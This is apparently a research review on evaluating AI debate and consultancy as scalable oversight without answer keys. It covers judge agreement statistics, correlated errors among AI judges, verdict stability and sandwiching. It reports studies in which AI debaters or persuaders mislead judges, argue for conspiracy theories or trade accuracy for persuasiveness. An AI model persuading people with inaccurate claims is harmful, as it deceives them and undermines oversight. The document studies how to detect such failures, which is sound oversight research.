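Most of these results required an answer key. Without one, researchers can still compute how often judges choose each answer under each condition. Consultancy is useful here because researchers can run it once with the consultant arguing for one answer and once with it arguing for the other.

Suppose judges choose A 75% of the time after a consultant argues for A, and 30% of the time after a consultant argues for B. The 45-point gap measures how much the consultant influences the verdict, and it can be computed without knowing the right answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) calculates accuracy by averaging the judge's accuracy with consultants who defend the right answer and with those who defend the wrong one. In this example, that average is close to the 50% expected from guessing, whichever answer is right.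 If A is right, the judges are correct 75% and 30% of the time, for an average of 52.5%. If B is right, they are correct 25% and 70% of the time, for an average of 47.5%.

More generally, let p be the share of judges who choose A after a consultant argues for A, and q the share who choose A after a consultant argues for B. The steering gap is s = p − q. Average accuracy is (p + q)/2 if A is right and 1 − (p + q)/2 if B is. Since p and q lie between 0 and 1, a positive gap keeps average accuracy between s/2 and 1 − s/2. A gap of 45 points therefore means that accuracy on that question is at most 77.5%, whichever answer is right. A gap of zero doesn't limit accuracy at all. Judges who choose A 90% of the time, whichever answer the consultant argues for, may be well informed or may be ignoring the consultant, and their accuracy is 90% if A is right and 10% if B is.

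So a large steering gap counts against consultancy, but a small one does not count in its favour. It also cannot show that debate is better, since the gap describes judges who hear one side. (The nearest equivalent for debates comes from swapping the debaters' sides.)

A change from the prior verdict is even harder to interpret. If 60% of judges choose A unaided and 70% do so after a debate, accuracy has risen by ten points if A is right and fallen by ten if B is. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 43% of the people who questioned a consultant changed their verdict, compared with 25% of those who read a debate and judged the same claims again. By that measure consultancy had the larger effect, yet only the debate readers became more accurate. The researchers also say that on subjective questions, a shift in belief would not necessarily mean better judgment or a better signal for training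 AI models.

Unchanged verdicts are more informative than changed ones. If no judge changes their verdict, the debate cannot have made the verdicts more accurate, although it may have given the judges better reasons for them. Researchers need to check each judge separately, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the overall score. When Claude judged with an assigned belief, its overall accuracy fell by only 1.5 points after the debates, but it changed about 14% of its verdicts.

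### Extra time and neutral briefings

Carro and colleagues did not include a group of judges who simply thought for longer, which is surprising because such a group would be easy to add. Extra time can matter a great deal. In a reading test cited by *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people with no time limit got 89% of the hard questions right, while people with 45 seconds got fewer than half. Part of that gap exists because the test's designers defined the hard questions as those that the hurried readers did badly on. The readers also had the text in front of them, so someone thinking for longer about an unfamiliar topic with nothing to read might gain much less. The closest equivalent for an AI judge is a prompt to reason step by step before answering, which either made no difference or lowered accuracy in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

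Comparing a debate with a neutral briefing is more revealing, because it could separate the value of argument from the value of information. Carro and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Shi and colleagues that came close to this comparison. People read about controversial issues either as a debate between AI personas or as ordinary search results. The debate did not shift their beliefs more than the search results did, though it seemed to somewhat protect people with a strong tendency towards bias.

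It is hard to know whether a briefing is neutral. Researchers can use the original article for a factual question, as they did in the 2024 experiments with hidden texts, but someone has to choose which facts go into a briefing on whether a city should close its centre to cars. Giving both sides equal space misleads the judge if nearly all the evidence favours one of them. Dividing the space in proportion to the evidence would be better, but the writer would have to know how strong each side's evidence is, which is much of what the judge is supposed to work out.

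Taking the facts from the debate itself does not make a briefing neutral. Suppose a debater made a false claim and the opponent exposed it. Leaving the claim out of the briefing does part of the judge's work, repeating it without the correction misinforms the judge, and including both reproduces part of the debate. Researchers also cannot test for neutrality by checking that the briefing leaves verdicts unchanged, because a fair account of one-sided evidence should change them.

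One partial remedy is to commission two briefings from writers who favour opposite answers but have both agreed to be fair. If 55% of judges choose A after one briefing and 65% after the other, the choice of writer changes the result by about ten percentage points. If 62% choose A after a debate, that result is within the range that changing the writer could produce.

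## Does agreement among judges show that a debate worked?

Agreement among judges is easy to compute because it needs only their verdicts. If 62% of judges choose A after a debate, two random judges will give the same verdict about 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses. If 95% choose A, two judges will agree about 90% of the time, but this does not show that the debate settled the question. In *Transect* (2026), Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, who built a tool for analysing long transcripts of AI agents, caution that agreement between AI judges helps to assess reliability but does not establish validity.

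### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of questions on which two judges give the same verdict. With more than two judges, researchers average over every pair. But even judges who ignore the debate will agree on some questions by chance, so most other measures try to correct for this. If pₐ is the percent agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, the corrected score is (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ). A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The corrected measures differ mainly in how they calculate pₑ.

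Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement by assuming that each judge answers at random but picks A as often as they actually did. If two judges each pick A 90% of the time, they would both pick A on 81% of questions and both pick B on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they agree on 90% of questions, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each picks A half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.80.

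Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. To calculate Dₑ, researchers pool all the judges' verdicts and work out how often two verdicts drawn from the pool would differ. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) presents alpha as a guide to how far researchers can trust their data to represent something worth analysing. Alpha also works for numerical ratings and for more than two judges.

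Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, defines chance agreement differently. In his model, judges guess on some questions and know the answer to the rest, so they can agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing. He assumes they agree half the time in those cases. He estimates the rate of guessing as 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of all verdicts that went to A, so chance agreement, pₑ, is 2p(1 − p). If 90% of verdicts went to A, pₑ is only 18%. He calls the resulting score AC1.

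| Measure | What counts as chance | Both pick A 90% of the time | Both pick A half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | No correction | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | Each judge answers at random at their own usual rate | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (many questions) | Random pairs from the pool of all verdicts | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Judges guess on some questions | 0.88 | 0.80 |

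The choice of agreement statistic matters most when nearly all verdicts go one way. In one of Gwet's examples, two raters agreed on 118 of 125 cases, yet Scott's pi, which pools verdicts much as alpha does, was slightly below zero, while AC1 was 0.94. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, kappa tends to be low despite high agreement once one outcome makes up more than 60% of cases. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports a kappa of 0.565 for one pair of clinicians' diagnoses, which a popular scale labels "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.757, which the scale labels "substantial". But that scale was made for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying it to AC1.

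Kappa is harder to interpret for debates, because answer A to one question usually has nothing to do with answer A to the next. If the letters were swapped on a random half of the questions, the two judges who each picked A 90% of the time would still favor the same answers and agree on 90% of questions. But each would now pick A about half the time, so kappa would rise from 0.44 to 0.80. The higher figure makes more sense when the letters are arbitrary, and the lower one when A always means something like "the claim is true", because two judges who tend to say yes would often agree without reading anything. Researchers should therefore report percent agreement as well as kappa, and explain how they labelled the answers.

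### Why judges might agree

Judges may agree after a debate because one debater produced evidence that settled the question. They may also agree because they all favour the longer argument, or because one debater was skilful enough to win with either answer. Judges from one political group or one model family may have agreed before the debate. Correcting for chance does not distinguish between these explanations, since it removes only the agreement expected by luck.

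Judges can agree on every verdict even when every verdict is wrong. If ten judges always side with the debater who writes more, and the debater with the wrong answer always writes more, all ten are wrong about every question. Percent agreement is 100%, and kappa, alpha and AC1 are all 1 as long as the judges choose each letter at least once. If the debater with the right answer always wrote more instead, the judges would be right every time and the scores would be the same.

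### Correlated errors among AI judges

Agreement would be much stronger evidence if judges made their mistakes independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

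The models made many of the same mistakes even on questions where at least 80% of the 100 people agreed. The answer key is debatable on questions that divided people, so some of the models' mistakes there may have been reasonable readings.

Kohli expresses this overlap as an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. ρ is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err on the same questions. With nine judges and a ρ of 0.39, the effective number is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% predicted for independent judges.

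Using judges from different companies does not make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two AI responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges, the panel's "effective number". Ten judges made from five smaller models had a correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of 3.5. A higher effective number does not guarantee better verdicts. A mixed panel of 11 large and small models had an effective number of 3.8, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three large models.

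*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across more than 350 models. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. In a debate with only two answers, two judges who are both wrong always agree.

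In *SLMJury* (2026), Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava tested how well 16 small models could judge whether a solution to a problem was correct. They also tried every three-judge jury that could be formed from the five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, a difference well within the margin of error. These judges could see the reference answer, so their task was more like marking an exam than judging a debate. A jury might help more where judges have to weigh arguments.

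Correlated judges can also make an experiment look more conclusive than it is. Ten judges who each read the same 100 debates produce 1,000 verdicts, but on only 100 debates. Hossain and colleagues compared two statistical tests on samples of 100 questions, one counting every vote separately and the other counting each question once. In up to 28% of samples, only the test that counted every vote found a significant difference.

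Researchers need an answer key to measure how correlated judges' errors are, and even then the average correlation can mislead. Hossain and colleagues kept the judges' votes fixed and changed 20% of the reference labels, choosing cases where judges with a strong bias towards one position had agreed. The measured correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel appeared more independent. Yet the verdicts with the most support were right only 79.1% of the time, down from 89.7% when the researchers had changed 5% of the labels.

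### Comparing AI judges with people

On subjective questions, researchers can at least check whether AI judges agree with people and not just with each other. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI judges with three people who rated answers in eight Indian languages. On how acceptable the language was, the average correlation was 0.36 both between AI judges and between people, but only 0.21 between an AI judge and a person. The AI judges seem to have shared a standard that the people only partly shared. On whether an answer met the task's checkable requirements, the correlation between an AI judge and a person was 0.42, close to the 0.47 between people.

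*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports a larger gap between AI and human agreement, in scores for how comprehensive some legal reasoning was. Alpha was 0.41 among three AI judges and 0.09 among three people, and each AI judge's scores correlated only weakly with the people's average (0.16 to 0.33). The paper concludes that the AI judges consistently followed a pattern of their own. That may be true, but the people agreed so little that their average is a weak standard, and any judge would struggle to match it.

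Judges can also give the same verdict for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI models 500 moral scenarios. Three leading models agreed with each other on 91.2% of verdicts, and people agreed with each other on 88.1%. In one set of scenarios, anyone who judged an action wrong also chose the principles it violated, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. The average overlap in principles (the number both judges chose divided by the number either chose) was 0.69 between the AI models, 0.42 between people and 0.35 between a person and a model. So when judges agree after a debate, it is worth asking which arguments persuaded them.

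### Is disagreement information or noise?

High agreement among judges may not be desirable on questions of value. Perspectivist researchers argue that taking a majority vote among annotators, the people who label data by hand, throws away real differences between them. Kohli cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) and Plank (2022) for the claim that people disagree systematically even about whether one sentence implies another. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), AI models chose "hard to say" more often when three human annotators had split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three differed. This suggests that the disagreement reflected something about the questions, not just carelessness.

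Some disagreements between judges are about how much weight to give each attribute of a response. *JudgeProfile* (2026) selected pairs of responses that divided 21 AI judges, so low agreement on winners was expected. Two judges chose the same winner only 49.8% of the time, but they agreed on 84.3% of the individual attributes, such as which response was more harmful. For seven people judging 21 such pairs, the figures were 57.6% and 92.8%. Despite the high average agreement on attributes, some disagreements were about facts. When AI judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time.

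Research on noise in human judgment gives a reason to worry when judges disagree. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, defines noise as unwanted variation between judgments that ought to match, as when similar crimes get very different sentences. Some of this variation comes from stable differences between people, such as one judge being stricter than another, so it remains even if every judge is sincere and consistent.

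These two views conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different uses of a verdict. If a person uses a debate to choose a holiday, it doesn't matter that someone else would reach a different verdict. But if a company uses debates to decide whose content to remove, users with similar posts can reasonably complain if their outcomes differ because different people judged them.

Researchers can partly tell whether judges disagree because of their values or because of noise by recording what the judges believe and care about. Suppose ten judges split evenly over whether a city should close its centre to cars. If the five who care most about clean air vote to close it and the five who care most about shops vote against, the split probably reflects their priorities. If the split is unrelated to both their priorities and their beliefs about the facts, noise is a more likely explanation.

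### Better ways to use agreement

Measuring agreement both before and after a debate shows whether the judges were already united, but not whether the debate moved them toward the right answer. On a question with two possible answers, A and B, if a share p of judges choose A, two random judges agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If half choose A before the debate and 80% do afterwards, agreement rises from 50% to 68%. It would rise by the same amount if 80% chose B.

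Judges can also become more accurate without agreeing more often. If human judges in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues had gone from 41.3% to 57.6% correct on every question, two random judges would have agreed 51.5% of the time before the debate and 51.2% after it. Researchers should collect verdicts before judges talk to each other, because judges in the minority often gave in to the majority in the same experiment.

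Agreement is more informative when it comes from groups that began on opposite sides. Suppose 80% of shopkeepers and 20% of residents at first want to keep cars in the city centre. A random shopkeeper and a random resident would agree 32% of the time. If 80% of both groups favour closing the centre to cars after the debate, they would agree 68% of the time. A bias in favour of shopkeepers could not easily explain this rise, but a bias that both groups share, such as trusting a confident tone, could.

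Cross-group agreement can also rise because people are confused. If the debate left everyone so unsure that they tossed a coin, a shopkeeper and a resident would agree 50% of the time, up from 32%. But agreement within each group would fall from 68% to 50%, whereas in the more hopeful case it would stay at 68%. Researchers should therefore report agreement both between and within groups.

Researchers can also compare judges who read different debates on the same question. Suppose 90% of judges choose A after one debate and 30% do after another. Two judges who read the same debate would agree an average of 70% of the time, but two who read different debates would agree only 34% of the time. Much of the agreement within each group would then come from the particular debate they read, perhaps because one debater was more skilful or thought of a better example. This becomes a less likely explanation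 if agreement stays high across debates with different debaters and different arguments. Agreement could still be high because the judges ignored the debates, so researchers need prior verdicts here too.

### What low agreement rules out

If a question has one right answer and judges split 60–40, at most 60% of them are right. Low agreement therefore shows that the debate did not reliably lead individual judges to the right answer on that question.

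The majority can be right even when agreement is low. If 101 judges each had a 60% chance of being right and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. If their errors were correlated, the majority could be little more reliable than a single judge.

When judges split 60–40 on a question of value, all of them may have reached a sound verdict, because people with different priorities may have good reasons to choose differently. The debate may also have corrected factual mistakes without changing anyone's mind about what to do. Two travellers might both learn that an expedited passport takes two weeks and still disagree about whether to go to Bali.

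## Does a verdict that lasts deserve more trust?

A traveller who picks Bali after a debate may pick Alaska when asked again a week later. Verdict stability is how often a judge gives the same verdict when asked again, and like agreement between judges, it can be measured without an answer key.

Researchers can test whether a verdict lasts using three methods. In a delayed retest, the judge answers the same question days or weeks later with nothing new to read. In a challenge test, the judge first thinks further or reads a new counterargument. In a coherence test, the judge answers related questions, and the researchers check whether the verdict fits those answers. A judge who decided by coin toss would often fail the delayed retest if they tossed again, but would pass if they remembered the first result. The judge who remembered might still change the verdict after the first good objection,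 while a judge with a firm prejudice could pass all three tests.

### What a delayed retest can measure

Suppose a judge picks A with probability 0.9, independently at each sitting. Two sittings then agree 82% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for two random judges. A judge who ignores the debate and always picks A agrees with themselves 100% of the time, so the prejudiced judge scores better on the retest.

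Changed verdicts limit how accurate a judge can be when each question has two answers and one of them is right. A judge who gives a different verdict at each of two sittings is right exactly once. If verdicts change on a share d of questions, average accuracy over the two sittings must therefore lie between d/2 and 1 − d/2. When 18% of verdicts change, average accuracy is at most 91%, but when none change, it could be anything from 0% to 100%.

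### How stable are moral choices?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to rate on a seven-point scale whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six dilemmas. The participants rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed so that fewer people would recognise the stories. On average, 14% of ratings crossed from one side of the scale to the other, from 8% for the most stable dilemma to 20% for the least.

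A 14% flip rate could mean that everyone gives their usual answer about 92% of the time. It could also mean that 72% of people never change their answer and the other 28% toss a coin. A third sitting would not distinguish the two explanations, because under both, 79% of people would give the same answer all three times. With four sittings, about 3% of people would split two–two under the first explanation and about 10% under the second.

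In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), people attended up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, they saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained and time spent waiting. Six pairs appeared in every session. In the larger of two studies, the 52 participants made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but only 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial pairs.

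These percentages differ from how often a person's answer changes between two sittings. Someone who gives their usual answer 90% of the time will give different answers at two random sittings 18% of the time. Given how much people in the study varied, two random answers from the same person to a controversial pair would differ roughly a fifth of the time.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Between 6% and 20% of answers differed from the person's usual choice, depending on the pair, and answers changed more often on pairs with more trade-offs.

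Carelessness does not seem to explain most of this. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, people had to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of cases. On the controversial pairs, they also took longer to give their unusual answers than their usual ones (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 for one pair).

Close calls better explain why people changed their answers. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate a weight βⱼ for each feature j, with the model ln(P(A)/P(B)) = Σ βⱼ(Aⱼ − Bⱼ), where Aⱼ and Bⱼ are the two patients' values for that feature. The right-hand side is the gap between the patients' total scores. With a gap of zero, each patient has a 50% chance of being chosen, and with a gap of 2.2, the higher-scoring patient has a 90% chance. People's answers to the controversial pairs were more stable when the gap was larger (a rank correlation of 0.54). Many of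 the changes were therefore on pairs where the person's own weights gave the two patients similar scores.

So perhaps 15% to 20% of verdicts on hard moral questions would change between sittings even without a debate. This benchmark is rough because choosing between two patients in ten seconds is very different from judging a long debate.

If an AI judge has had no further training and doesn't remember the first sitting, asking it again a month later measures only the randomness in how it produces answers. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 14 choices about which patient should get a kidney, 60 times each. Eight of the models gave their less common answer only 0.2% to 6.2% of the time. One of them was Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge in the 2025 debates on moral dilemmas. It gave its usual answer about 94% of the time, but when two patients differed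 only in how many dependents they had, it preferred the one with fewer, while most people chose the one with more.

### How long does AI persuasion last?

A delayed retest would be more useful if misleading arguments wore off faster than good ones. Studies of AI persuasion give little reason to expect this.

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 people in the UK talk to AI models about political issues. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate change in their opinions remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a later version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it became more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The study did not compare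 how long the effects of accurate and inaccurate arguments lasted.

Much less of the effect remains after a longer period. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* includes a follow-up with 2,782 people five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. A debate's effect could therefore look fairly lasting after one month and nearly gone after ten. People forget good arguments too, so fading doesn't show that the arguments were bad. In the original conversations, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

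Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, come closest to testing whether better arguments produce longer-lasting verdicts. They built two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one from consequences. In a preregistered study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two versions, and two weeks after that they judged them alone again.

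Each version moved people towards its own principles, and both changes lasted at least two weeks. The shift towards rules had faded somewhat by then (p = 0.017), while the shift towards consequences showed no clear decline (p = 0.116). On dilemmas where the two theories conflict, the groups moved in opposite directions. If those dilemmas have right answers, some people made a lasting move away from them.

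Lyu and colleagues infer that people had internalised the arguments. But some participants may have remembered their answers from two weeks earlier, since the dilemmas were the same. This study also had no group that never talked to an AI. A second study, with 274 people, had such a group but no follow-up.

### Challenging the verdict

A counterargument may expose a mistaken verdict that would survive a delay. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 1,092 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o that had almost none of its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between the sizes of these shifts could easily be chance (p = 0.23), even though an automated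 fact-check rated about 91% of the theories across the project as false.

The people who had heard the case for a theory then talked to a second AI, which rebutted the false claims. Their belief in it fell by 19.2 points, to almost six points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the researchers also told these people that the first AI had misled them, which would not happen in a challenge test. The researchers didn't try to talk the other group out of its more accurate beliefs, so the study doesn't show that true beliefs would have survived a challenge better.

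A challenger that is free to lie could make the test useless, because it might overturn sound verdicts as easily as mistaken ones. In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate information. When it argued for the theories, it then raised belief in them by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without that instruction, but it still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against them. Researchers should therefore check the facts in a counterargument before any judge reads it.

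### Reflective equilibrium

Irving and Askell's standard for questions of value was Rawls's reflective equilibrium. The philosopher Norman Daniels, whom Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong quote, describes the method as "working back and forth" between judgments about cases, the principles behind them and the theories that bear on both. A person can revise any of these until they fit together.

For example, a judge might vote to close the city centre to cars because clean air matters more than lost trade, but oppose a ban on wood stoves that pollute just as much. She could change her mind about either one, or find a relevant difference between them, such as that some homes have no other heating. Whichever she chooses, she will have checked her final verdict on cars against a similar case, which she had not done when she first voted.

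The method gives grounds to distrust verdicts that change for no reason. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that two incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. They add that someone who makes both is in much the same position as two equally competent people who disagree, but they see no problem with a change that follows from new reasons. On this view, a considered verdict may have changed several times before it was reached.

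The political scientist James Fishkin applies a similar idea to public opinion. In his deliberative polls, a random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issue in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. The final answers indicate what the public might think if it had more information and a better chance to consider the issue, so some researchers would use such groups as reference panels.

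One objection is that reflection can entrench a mistake. A judge who thinks about a verdict for a week may spend that time collecting reasons in its favour, and will then repeat the verdict with more confidence.

The verdict a judge settles on may also depend on the order in which she hears the arguments. Suppose one judge first hears from a shopkeeper facing bankruptcy and adopts the principle that a city should not destroy livelihoods. When she later hears about air pollution, she looks for remedies that keep the shops open. Another judge first meets a child with asthma, decides that health matters most, and later looks for ways to compensate the shops. The two judges can reach opposite verdicts even though each has a coherent set of views.

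Even two people who hear everything in the same order may reach different verdicts because they started with different priorities, a problem Baumgaertner and Lassiter raise for communities. Both verdicts might then pass every retest, even if the question has one right answer and one of the verdicts is wrong.

### Checking related answers

The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues used an answer key to score some judges on a related pair of claims. A coherence test doesn't need a key because it measures only whether a judge's answers fit together. With enough comparable questions, researchers can estimate a judge's priorities from their answers to the other questions and check whether those priorities predict the verdict.

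This method needs a baseline because its estimates are imprecise. In the larger kidney study, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session. On average, two models of the same person made the same choice on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. Even for simulated people who followed one fixed rule, the figure was only 89%. Measured against that baseline, real people fell about nine points short of perfect consistency, rather than twenty.

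A coherence test and a delayed retest can also give different results. Keswani and colleagues split their 404 participants at the median on how consistently they answered repeated pairs and on how similar the models of their choices were from one session to the next. Of these participants, 55 were below the median for repeated answers but above it for their models, and 49 showed the reverse pattern. The first pattern can occur when someone weighs the same considerations every time but changes their answer on close calls.

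Many debate questions have no set of 60 comparable cases, so researchers can instead change the fact that the judge says decided the verdict. A traveller who chose Bali because an expedited passport takes two weeks should probably reconsider if it takes eight. If the verdict stays the same, either the stated reason was not the deciding one or the judge is ignoring new information.

### A retest design

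A better experiment would randomly assign judges to four groups. Everyone would give a prior verdict first.

| Group | First session | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, then retest | Read the debate and give a verdict | Give a verdict again |
| Debate, then challenge | Read the debate and give a verdict | Read the strongest counterargument, then give a verdict |
| No debate, then retest | Read something unrelated and give a verdict | Give a verdict again |
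| No debate, then challenge | Read something unrelated and give a verdict | Read the strongest counterargument, then give a verdict |

The groups that saw no debate show how much verdicts change without one. This matters most when researchers want to know whether people who changed their minds after a debate keep their new verdict. If judges pick A 90% of the time whatever they read, about 9% will say A before the debate and B after it, and 90% of those will say A again a month later. The debate will seem to have had an effect that faded, even though it had no effect.

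Researchers should prepare counterarguments to both answers, so that each judge sees the best case against their own verdict. They should also vary the wording and order of the answers, as the moral-choice studies did, to make it harder for judges to repeat an answer from memory. Another follow-up after six months or more would be useful, given how much persuasion fades after the first follow-up.

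Researchers can measure how much of a debate's effect lasts by comparing the share of judges who choose A with the share in the control group. If 70% choose A right after the debate and 58% do a month later, while the control group stays at 50%, then 8 of the original 20 percentage points remain, or 40% of the effect. Researchers should also count how many judges changed their verdicts.

Suppose the counterargument changes the verdicts of 45% of the judges who saw no debate but only 20% of those who did. The debate may have shown its readers the objection and a good reply to it, or it may have made them stubborn. To find out which, researchers could ask the judges who saw the debate to explain the objection and why it fails, and then tell them that a fact they had relied on has changed. Judges with good reasons should be able to give that explanation and should take the changed fact into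 account.

### What a changed verdict shows

A judge may change a verdict because of tiredness or mood, or because they have thought of something new. Keswani and colleagues found that some people relied on fewer features of the patients in later sessions. They may have been tiring, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. The researchers conclude that choices alone rarely show which explanation is right, so a retest should also ask judges for their reasons each time.

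If each sitting were an independent draw, about as many judges would change their verdict from A to B as from B to A. If 15% move one way and 3% the other, chance is unlikely to be the cause, which may instead be a new argument or something in the news. Equal movement in both directions doesn't prove that the changes are noise, because the same new fact can push people with different priorities towards different answers.

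A good debate can make verdicts less stable. Suppose a judge who has never thought about the shops would vote to close the city centre every time. After the debate, she sees that the arguments are nearly balanced and votes for closure 60% of the time. The chance that two of her votes agree falls from 100% to 52%, although she now understands the question better.

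## Can a panel of experts or reflective people stand in for the answer key?

A retest compares a judge's verdicts with the same judge's earlier ones. Researchers can instead compare the verdicts with the conclusions of a reference panel, a group of people better placed to answer the questions. The panel's conclusions replace the answer key, so a judge's score is the share of verdicts that match them.

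The two main kinds of panel are expert and deliberative. An expert panel has more time and information than the judge. If the question is whether a city should close its centre to cars, the panel might be transport researchers who spend a week studying traffic counts and shop takings. A deliberative panel consists of ordinary people, usually a random sample, who are briefed on the question and discuss it, as in Fishkin's polls. The researchers can better predict how the closure would affect the air and the shops, while the random sample can better represent how much residents care about each.

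### How a worse judge can score higher

Suppose each question has two answers, one of them right, and the panel picks the right one 80% of the time. One judge is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the panel's. The judge and the panel will both be right on 72% of questions (0.9 × 0.8) and both wrong on 2% (0.1 × 0.2), so they will agree 74% of the time. A second judge who shares all the panel's opinions will agree with it every time but be right only 80% of the time.

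| Judge | Right | Agrees with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 80% |
| Makes errors unrelated to the panel's | 90% | 74% |
| Shares all the panel's opinions | 80% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |

A judge who shares the panel's opinions gets the best score, higher than a judge who is never wrong. An AI judge could easily come to share those opinions, because it learned from text that experts wrote.

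If the panel is right with probability r and the judge with probability j, and their errors are independent, the two agree with probability a = rj + (1 − r)(1 − j). As long as the panel does better than chance, a can't be higher than r. So if a judge agrees 95% of the time with a panel that is right 80% of the time, they must make some of the same mistakes.

### Sandwiching

The idea of checking AI oversight against experts goes back to sandwiching, a 2021 proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned it into an experimental design. Researchers choose a task on which an AI model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert, hence the name. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts or anything experts have written. For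 example, people with no medical training might try to get a model to give only sound medical advice. At the end, experts evaluate how well the non-experts did.

In a debate, the judge would be the non-expert. Bowman and colleagues think debate suits the design because a debater defending a wrong answer has to mislead the judge, which makes the test hard and realistic.

Their own experiment had no experts and used exam and reading questions that already had answer keys. People had five minutes to answer the reading questions, which were about stories that normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. People who could chat with an AI model beat the model alone by about ten percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The researchers left out one of the five participants on each task for doing too well unaided (84% on the exam questions, against 57% for the others). This fits the design,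 which needs people who lack the expertise, but it also shows how much the result can depend on who counts as a non-expert. The study is good evidence that sandwiching experiments are feasible, but it couldn't show how well experts can replace an answer key.

Sandwiching also assumes that when a non-expert and an expert disagree, the expert is right. That is reasonable for drug doses, but less so for whether to close a city centre to cars. If most transport researchers would close it and most residents wouldn't, the residents may have missed something, or they may care more about being able to drive to the shops.

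### What medicine does without a perfect test

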